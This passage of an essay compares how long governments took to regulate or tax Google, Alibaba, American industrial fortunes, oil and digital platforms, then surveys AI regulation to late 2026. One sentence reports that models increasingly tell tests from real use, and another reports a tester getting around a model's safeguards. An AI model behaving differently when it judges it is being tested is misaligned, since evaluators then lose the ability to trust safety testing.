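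Google's revenue doubled 1.9 times between the opening of the European inquiry and the 2017 decision. It doubled 3.4 times between the FTC's first inquiry in 2011 and the American remedies in 2025. In China, Alibaba's revenue doubled 3.2 times between JD.com's complaint and the fine, partly because it bought other companies. China's six-year lag was less than half as long as the American one, but Alibaba's revenue grew almost as much in that time as Google's did during the American lag.

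The next table gives the lags in the same form as before, with unfinished cases counted to 2026.

| Case | First commercial operation | First official complaint or inquiry | Time to first law | Time to binding power | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Google | 1998* | 2010 | 2022: 24 / 12 | 2017: 19 / 7 | none shown: more than 28 / 16 |
| US: Google | 1998* | 2011* | more than 28 / 15* | 2025*: 27 / 14 | none shown: more than 28 / 15 |
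| US: Meta | 2004 | 2019 | more than 22 / 7* | more than 22 / 7 | more than 22 / 7 |
| China: Alibaba | 2003* | 2015* | 2018*: 15 / 3 | 2021: 18 / 6 | none shown: more than 23 / 11 |

Google did not sell advertising until 2000, and counting from that year instead of 1998 would reduce the first number in each of its pairs by two years. Alibaba was founded in 1999, but its count starts in 2003, when it opened its Taobao marketplace. The 2015 complaint against Alibaba came from a competitor, and the 2018 law covered online commerce in general.

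The American entries under "first law" count only statutes aimed at platforms. The Standard Oil table left this column blank for later companies, but Europe and China also had general competition laws before they passed newer laws, so leaving only the United States blank here would hide that Congress has not passed such a statute.

The 2011 inquiry is a debatable start date for Google because the 2020 suit was mainly about its default contracts, which were not the focus of the FTC's public decision in 2013. Counting from the Justice Department's review in 2019 cuts the time the government took to gain binding power over Google from 14 years to six. The end date would be later if the appeals court overturned the 2025 order, and earlier if the count included the narrow conditions the Justice Department imposed in 2011 on Google's purchase of a company that made flight-search software.

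## Taxing new fortunes, oil income and digital profits

A legislature can tax a profitable company without proving that it broke the law, so taxes can arrive sooner than antitrust judgments. Britain passed its North Sea oil tax a month before the first cargo of British oil came ashore. But Congress let the first American income tax lapse in 1872, two years after Rockefeller founded Standard Oil, and did not tax the largest incomes heavily until 1917. Governments have also struggled for more than a decade to tax internet platforms, and American pressure undid part of their main agreement in 2026.

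Tax needs its own measure because a tax can exist for years and collect very little. When the permanent American income tax began in 1913, a person with an income of $1 million owed about 6 per cent of it. For each tax, the time to first law ends when the tax is enacted, and the time to effect ends in the first year the state collected at least a quarter of the new income. The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary. Using a tenth instead would move the American date by only one year, but the choice matters more for digital taxes.

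### American fortunes, 1861 to 1918

Congress created the first American income tax in the Revenue Act of 1861, according to *History of the US Income Tax* (Terrell 2004). The tax was meant to pay for the Civil War, and Congress rewrote it in 1862 before collecting it. The rates later rose to 5 per cent on incomes between $600 and $5,000 and 10 per cent above that, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Sixteenth Amendment Timeline*. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, says the tax did not last partly because officials could work out a manufacturer's income fairly easily but not a farmer's, and most Americans still worked in farming in 1860. Congress gave up the tax just as the incomes easiest to tax began to grow quickly.

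For the next four decades the federal government raised most of its revenue from taxes that ordinary buyers paid. According to the Congressional Research Service, customs duties supplied 49 per cent of federal revenue between 1863 and 1913, and excise taxes on goods such as alcohol and tobacco supplied another 40 per cent.

In 1894 Congress passed an income tax of 2 per cent on incomes above $4,000 so that it could lower tariffs. The Constitution required Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1881 that the Civil War income tax was not a direct tax, but in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust* (1895) it decided by five votes to four that a tax on income from property was direct. Dividing an income tax by population was unworkable. If two states had equal populations but one was twice as rich, both would owe the same total, so people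 in the poorer state would pay twice the rate.

In 1898, to help pay for the war with Spain, Congress taxed large oil and sugar refiners at 0.25 per cent of their gross receipts above $250,000. The tax fell mainly on Standard Oil and the Sugar Trust. Congress repealed it in 1902, before the Supreme Court upheld it.

By 1909 supporters of an income tax had nearly enough votes in the Senate to pass another and dare the Court to strike it down. Senator Nelson Aldrich, who opposed the tax, offered them a 1 per cent tax on company profits and a constitutional amendment, which he expected the states to reject. Congress approved the Sixteenth Amendment that July, and the states ratified it on 3 February 1913. The *Pollock* decision had delayed the income tax by 18 years. Even then only one person in 271 paid the new tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *From Lincoln to Clinton*.

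The table shows the top tax rate and the share of a $1 million income that a single person owed, calculated from the rate schedules. The share is lower than the top rate because that rate applied only to income above a high threshold.

| Year of rates | Top rate | Share of a $1 million income owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1865 | 10% | 10% |
| 1894 (struck down) | 2% | 2% |
| 1913 | 7% | 6% |
| 1916 | 15% | 10% |
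| 1917 | 67% | 48% |
| 1918 | 77% | 70% |
| 1925 | 25% | 24% |

In 1915 the individual income tax supplied only 5.9 per cent of federal revenue, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Congress began raising rates in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, to pay for rearmament. *Financing, World War I* recounts that Claude Kitchin, a powerful congressman from North Carolina, thought the "New York people" would be less keen on rearmament if they had to pay for it. Also in 1916, Congress created the federal estate tax, with a top rate of 10 per cent, which it raised to 25 per cent in 1917. The estate tax could reach wealth that the income tax missed, such as gains on shares that the owner never sold.

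Congress also taxed "excess profits", the part of a company's profit above a normal return on its invested capital. The 1917 Act set the normal return at 7 to 9 per cent and taxed profit above it at rates that rose with the company's return, from 20 to 60 per cent. A company with a 9 per cent allowance that earned 30 per cent on its capital owed about a fifth of its total profit. This tax raised most of the wartime tax revenue, according to the Museum of American Finance, and taxes of all kinds paid for about a third of the war effort. *War Revenue Act Passed in U.S* reports that tax revenue rose from $809 million in 1917 to $3.6 billion a year later.

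Only part of the increase lasted. Congress abolished the excess profits tax in 1921 and cut the top income tax rate to 25 per cent by 1925. Receipts from personal and corporate income taxes fell from more than 4.5 per cent of national income in 1920 and 1921 to a little over 2 per cent later in the decade, according to *US Income Tax History*.

### War or inequality?

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage believe that mass mobilisation for war, more than inequality or democracy, led countries to tax the rich heavily. *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) compares countries that fought in the First World War with countries that did not. Their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, extends this work using top income tax rates in 20 democracies from 1800 on, according to the Cato Institute's publication of the same name.

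Their main method is a "difference in differences". It takes the change in tax rates in the countries that mobilised and subtracts the change over the same years in those that did not, which removes any trend common to both groups. Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of the book, gives the averages. The top rate rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920 in the countries that mobilised, and from 10 to 17 per cent in the others:

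(63 − 4) − (17 − 10) = 52 percentage points

The same comparison gives a smaller difference for the Second World War, partly because rates started higher and partly because neutral countries raised theirs too.

Explanations other than mobilisation fit the evidence poorly. In 1900, advanced economies where all men could vote had a lower average top tax rate than those where some men could not, and rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Countries did not usually respond to rising inequality by taxing the rich more. *The Conscription of Wealth* found no systematic link with left-wing governments either. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, which covers inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, again found that mobilisation mattered more than the right to vote.

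Scheve and Stasavage attribute the pattern to ideas about fairness. When a state conscripts young men, many of them poor, it becomes easier to argue that the rich owe something in return. In their classification of arguments about fair taxation in the British Parliament, the share that described a tax as compensation for another inequality in state policy rose from under 6 per cent before the war to 62 per cent during it. In *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Stanford News Service interview published by the Freeman Spogli Institute, Scheve said that the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

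Hemel agrees with them about when taxes rose but doubts their explanation. He argues that if soldiers make the greatest sacrifice, fairness would justify higher taxes on everyone who stayed at home, not just the rich. Their explanation also does not easily explain why the top American rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War. He suggests that the poor may instead have had more bargaining power because armies needed them to fight.

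Comparisons between countries cannot separate the effect of demands for fairness from that of the need for money, because conscription, war debt and other changes arrived together. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) instead compares places within one country, matching the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to the 509 parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. These constituencies shared the same national war debt, but deaths varied between them. For each extra percentage point of conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the link was strongest among Conservatives. This is good evidence that demands for fairness had an effect of their own, though Tchaouchev says it does not rule out the need for money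 as another cause.

Other work suggests that war does not always raise taxes on the rich. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found some evidence that countries with severe damage to factories and buildings raised these taxes much less, because their governments wanted private capital for rebuilding. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent the increase.

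Some historians of the United States give inequality a larger role. Thomas Piketty attributes the adoption of the American income tax to a movement against the growing concentration of wealth, according to Financial History (2022). Brownlee (2016), in *The World War I Regime*, also finds that pressure to tax by ability to pay had built up before the war. Congress voted for an income tax in peacetime in both 1894 and 1913, which fits these accounts of the law's adoption. But rates reached a substantial level only in 1917, which fits Scheve and Stasavage's account of the rates. Nobody knows how long the top rate would have stayed at 7 per cent in peacetime, so an estimate based on this case should treat the time to effect as a lag that the war cut short.

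### Oil income and the obsolescing bargain

Governments with oil could tax a new source of wealth without waiting for a war. In Venezuela, foreign companies began exporting oil in 1917. Gumersindo Torres, the minister responsible, wrote a stricter oil law in 1920, but the companies lobbied the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, who dismissed Torres and gave them a more favourable law in 1922. The state won better terms two decades later. Mexico had nationalised its oil in 1938, and during the Second World War the American government preferred secure supplies to a dispute over terms. Venezuela's 1943 law raised royalties and, together with a new income tax, aimed to give the state about half of the profits. A 1948 law guaranteed the fifty-fifty split.

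Saudi Arabia got the same terms in December 1950 from Aramco, the American company that produced its oil. Three of Aramco's four owners were successors of Standard Oil. The American government bore much of the cost by letting Aramco subtract the Saudi tax from its American tax bill. The Saudis had also seen a smaller American company, Pacific Western, agree in 1949 to pay 55 cents a barrel for oil from a neighbouring area, well above what Aramco was paying. The economist Raymond Vernon observed that such rivalry weakens any single company's bargaining position (cited in Vivoda 2008).

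Vernon named the broader pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, the government needs its money and skill, so the company can demand generous terms. Once the company has drilled the wells and built the pipelines, it cannot take them away, so the government can demand more.

Suppose an oilfield costs $100 million to develop and then earns $20 million a year above its running costs for ten years. Leaving interest aside, the company will not invest if it expects the state to take more than half of the $200 million, because it would not recover the $100 million. But once it has spent that money, it does better to keep pumping than to leave as long as it keeps anything above running costs, so the state can take nearly all of the $20 million a year.

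Companies know this in advance. Economists call it a hold-up problem, and Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, show how an investment treaty can solve it by preventing the state from changing the terms later. Companies once also relied on their home governments to use force. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, studied oil and gas fields worldwide after the United States, Britain and France sharply reduced military intervention on behalf of their companies in the late 1960s. Companies from those countries began to delay production by two to four years. The delay cost each host country about $1 billion a year in revenue, but the host governments' larger share of the profits made up for it. A state's leverage therefore depends on both what the company's home government will do and whether the company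 can leave.

The North Sea taxes came much faster, about six years after oil was discovered. Companies found oil in both the British and Norwegian sectors in late 1969. In 1973 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, warned that the oil companies could use losses from elsewhere to avoid British tax on North Sea profits. Then the world oil price quadrupled. Britain passed the Oil Taxation Act in May 1975, and Norway passed its law in June, adding a special tax of 25 per cent to its ordinary company tax of 50.8 per cent.

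The British law created a petroleum revenue tax of 45 per cent on the profits of each field, on top of a royalty and the ordinary company tax. Consider £100 of revenue from a field that has already recovered its costs, ignoring running costs and special allowances:

- The royalty of 12.5 per cent takes £12.50 and leaves £87.50.
- The petroleum revenue tax takes 45 per cent of that, or £39.40, and leaves £48.10.
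- Company tax at 52 per cent takes £25.00, and the company keeps about £23.

The state's nominal share was therefore about 77 per cent, but companies could first deduct what they had spent on exploration and platforms. The government collected only £81 million from North Sea oil and gas in the 1976–77 tax year, and £2.3 billion in 1979–80, after large-scale production began.

Britain also illustrates Vernon's argument. Once the platforms were in place, the government raised the petroleum revenue tax to 60, 70 and then 75 per cent between 1979 and 1983. In 1993, when it needed companies to look for smaller and more expensive fields, it cut the rate to 50 per cent and exempted new fields.

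### Why digital profits were harder to tax

A digital platform's most valuable assets are its software, data and brand, and a company can transfer the legal rights to them by contract. A subsidiary in a low-tax country can then charge the group's other companies for using them, which moves profit to that country. In 2017 Google sent about €20 billion through a Dutch company to Bermuda, which had no tax on company profits. Nothing comparable to an oil rig tied that profit to the countries where people were searching. Google's users mostly stayed where they were, though, so governments later tried to tax sales to them instead of profits.

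The United States at first protected online business from some taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The Act did not exempt platforms from federal tax on their profits, so it explains little of their low tax bills abroad. Like Section 230, it is better evidence of Congress's aims than of how fast Congress could act.

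The international effort began in 2013, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a plan against profit shifting. The OECD's 2015 reports contained no agreement on how to tax digital companies. The European Commission proposed a 3 per cent EU tax on digital revenue in 2018, but EU tax laws need the support of every member state, and a few, including Ireland, refused.

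Individual countries then introduced their own taxes. India had taxed foreign online advertising since 2016. In July 2019 France passed a digital services tax of 3 per cent on large companies' French revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. Britain's 2 per cent tax took effect in April 2020.

These taxes fall on revenue because companies find it hard to move a sale to a French user out of France. The drawback is that the burden depends on the company's profit margin:

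share of profit taken = tax rate ÷ profit margin

A 3 per cent tax on revenue takes 10 per cent of the profit of a company with a 30 per cent profit margin, but 60 per cent of the profit of one with a 5 per cent margin. Companies can also pass the tax on, as Amazon did by raising its fees for French and British merchants. Britain raised about £800 million from its digital services tax in 2024–25, roughly 0.1 per cent of its total tax revenue.

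The United States treated digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies. In June 2020 it opened an investigation into ten of these taxes, existing or planned, and later proposed tariffs of up to 25 per cent on $880 million of goods from six countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariff Threat on Five Countries Lifted in Digital Tax Dispute*. The Biden administration announced the tariffs on 2 June 2021 and immediately suspended them to allow time for talks. A month later 130 countries and jurisdictions joined an OECD agreement. That autumn the United States dropped its planned tariffs on five European countries, which could keep their taxes until the agreement's new rules replaced them.

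### The 2021 agreement and what survives of it

The agreement had two parts. "Pillar One" would have given countries the right to tax part of the profits that the largest companies made from their residents, in return for abolishing digital services taxes. It covered companies with more than €20 billion in worldwide revenue:

profit moved = 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

Under the OECD agreement, a company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit would have had $5 billion of that profit divided among the countries where it made its sales. This part of the agreement needed a treaty, which governments never signed. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States.

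Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 per cent in each country where a large company operates. If a subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, a government can collect the missing 10 per cent, or $100 million, ignoring a deduction for payroll and physical assets. The subsidiary's country can claim it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. The EU adopted the rules in December 2022, and the first national taxes took effect in 2024.

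Republicans in Congress responded by proposing Section 899, which would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. They dropped it after the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exempt American multinationals from the two back-up claims, on the grounds that the United States already taxed its companies' foreign profits. More than 140 countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026, and it applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026).

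Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* explains that the exemption leaves domestic top-up taxes in place. An American company that books profits in Ireland, which has such a tax, still owes 15 per cent there. But if it books them in a tax haven without one, no foreign government can collect the difference under these rules. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges, writing for a group that campaigns against tax havens, still prefer this to abandoning the minimum tax. That seems right for the largest platforms, since much of their foreign profit passes through Ireland.

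Digital services taxes have also survived, though not everywhere. Canada gave up its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A year later more than a dozen countries had such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that went ahead with a digital services tax, even if it had signed a trade deal with the United States. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU, which had ratified such a deal the day before, did not give way.

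It is unclear how seriously to take the threat. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, and TaxProf Blog's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariffs in Response to European DSTs* (2026) suggests that he may have made the threat mainly to draw attention. Yet Canada's retreat shows that a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. American tariffs now give the platforms some of the protection that Western military power once gave the oil companies.

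### Dates and lags

The table uses the same pairs and asterisks as before, with unfinished cases counted to 2026. Time to effect ends in the first year that the state took at least a quarter of the new income.

| Case | First commercial operation | First official complaint or inquiry | Time to first law | Time to binding power | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: industrial fortunes | 1870* | 1893* | 1913*: 43 / 20 | 1913*: 43 / 20 | 1917: 47 / 24 |
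| Venezuela: oil | 1917 | 1920* | 1943*: 26 / 23 | 1943*: 26 / 23 | 1943*: 26 / 23 |
| Saudi Arabia: oil | 1939 | 1950* | 1950: 11 / 0 | 1950: 11 / 0 | 1950: 11 / 0 |
| Britain: North Sea oil | 1975 | 1973 | 1975: 0 / 2 | 1975: 0 / 2 | about 1979*: 4 / 6 |
| Norway: North Sea oil | 1971 | 1974* | 1975: 4 / 1 | 1975: 4 / 1 | by 1980*: at most 9 / 6 |
| France: digital services tax | 1998* | 2013* | 2019: 21 / 6 | 2019: 21 / 6 | more than 28 / 13* |
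| OECD minimum tax | 1998* | 2013 | 2022*: 24 / 9 | 2024: 26 / 11 | more than 28 / 13* |

The American row starts with Standard Oil's founding, and its complaint date is December 1893, when President Cleveland supported a tax on some corporate investment income. The row leaves out the 1894 law because the Supreme Court struck it down. Counting the 1898 tax on refiners' receipts would reduce the time to first law to 28 years from the founding and 5 years from the complaint. In Venezuela, royalties may have given the state a quarter of the profits in some years before 1943. The Saudi complaint date is the year of the negotiations, and the Norwegian complaint date is the date of a government report on oil's role in society. The North Sea dates of effect are estimates from tax receipts.

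Both digital rows start with Google's founding and count the OECD plan as the first complaint. The minimum tax row uses the EU's 2022 law rather than the 2021 agreement, which bound nobody until countries legislated. A 15 per cent minimum could never take a quarter of a company's profits, so the last entry in that row reflects the design of the tax as well as delay. If the threshold were a tenth of profits instead, the French tax would have met it from the start for companies with margins of 30 per cent or less. Google's revenue went through about one and a half doublings between the OECD plan and the French law, and nearly three between the plan and 2025.

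## Government responses to AI up to December 2026

No government is yet known to have broken up an AI company or taxed the gains from AI in particular, and these are the measures that matter most for economic power. Governments have moved faster on safety. The EU had a law in force 20 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to withdraw two models within hours. But Congress has not yet passed a law on the most advanced models.

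### Start dates and growth

The lags in this section run mainly from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, but few people outside the industry used it and it gave nobody much economic power. Counting from 2020 would add about two years to every lag. Official inquiries began in 2023. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March, and in May a US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who recommended that the government license the most powerful models.

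The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. People adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is more than a threefold increase.

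Revenue grew at a similar rate. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, which is 3.3 doublings in two years. After the first American inquiry into Google, its revenue took 14 years to grow by the same factor, though it started from a far larger base.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The member states and the European Parliament added those rules during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT's release. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal and 20 months after ChatGPT's release. The EU managed this so soon after ChatGPT only because it was already working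 on a law.

The Act's duties start in stages. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the duties for model makers until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since then the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrections. The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

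The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests do not count as binding power. In October, incidents at AI companies gave the Office what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls its first test. By early December, the Office appears not to have fined a company or ordered one to change a model.

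Staffing may slow the EU AI Office down. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the Commission fines model makers directly, which avoids the uneven enforcement by national regulators that has slowed the EU's privacy law. Lawfare considers the Digital Services Act, an EU law on harmful content, the closest precedent. Its rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings within months but didn't impose its first fine, on the social network X, until December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come in late 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release.

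The EU has also postponed part of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers and police use to make decisions about people, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies and member states objected that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

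From 2 December 2026, the same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had already begun investigating such images in January 2026, when it opened a case against X over its AI tool Grok under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

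The postponement illustrates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which AI improves quickly but evidence of its risks emerges slowly. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities, and waiting does not guarantee better evidence.

China was faster than the EU. In July 2023 seven of its agencies issued rules for generative AI services, which took effect that August. Companies had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public, so the government's review came before release and delayed it.

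### American state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train. It would have required their developers to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The cost threshold would also have covered less over time, because computing gets cheaper every year and developers could soon have trained a model of the same size for less than $100 million.

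Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

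| Law | Passage | Duties begin | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | Powers from Aug 2026; no fine known |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force Aug 2024 | Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | – |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed Sept 2024 | – | – |
| California SB 53 | Signed Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | None known |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | – |
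| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Jan 2027; audits from 2028 | – |

As with the railroads, the states acted before Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The state laws mainly require disclosure and leave companies free to decide which models to build and sell. They are closer to the 1887 requirement that railroads publish their rates than to the power to set those rates, which the federal government gained in 1906.

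### Bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, one proposal would have created a "kill switch" for AI and another would have banned superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the Senate bills to advance.

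By December, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's bill would rely on independent organisations to check models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
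- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also use independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others by doing something unintended. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

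Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. If an industry's revenue kept growing as fast as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025, it would grow to more than five times its original size over those 18 months.

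### The June 2026 export controls

The White House had acted before without a new statute. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not restrict what they could release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Trump's own order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, he first planned a 90-day review of such models before release, but dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow the United States down against China. On 2 June he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers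 could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fable had been out for three days. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had previewed the model for the government and worked with officials to reduce its risks.

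The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He added that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find.

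In late June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos again, though Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the export controls still applied to everyone else. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and access was due to return the next day.

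### Why a letter was faster than a law

The Commerce Department could act at once because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Under the department's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Normally the department publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before it adds a control. It can skip those steps by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence. The department had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia over sales to China.

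Very few people had to agree to the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed it and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). A bill, by contrast, must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature.

Italy's data protection authority had similarly used an older power in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The order came four months after ChatGPT's release and more than a year before the AI Act came into force.

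The American letter was issued quickly, which left its legal basis less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses. One provision the department cited concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, because a user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

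The department's best reply is probably that access could slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the same regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. He still considers the department's legal authority plausible. A user of the models sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

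The June controls are also weak evidence that the government can check economic power. They dealt with hacking and applied to one company, while its competitors kept selling comparable models. A ban like that can shift customers to another large firm without making the industry less concentrated.

### Review without a statute

The letter changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but the free-market R Street Institute also describes the June controls as the mandatory approval that his order had ruled out.

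Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in October which models it covered. The secrecy makes the response hard to date, because outsiders cannot tell when a request became an order.

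*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump signed another order and a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This gives them three months, much less than the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, but missing the deadline would not break the law.

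### Antitrust and tax

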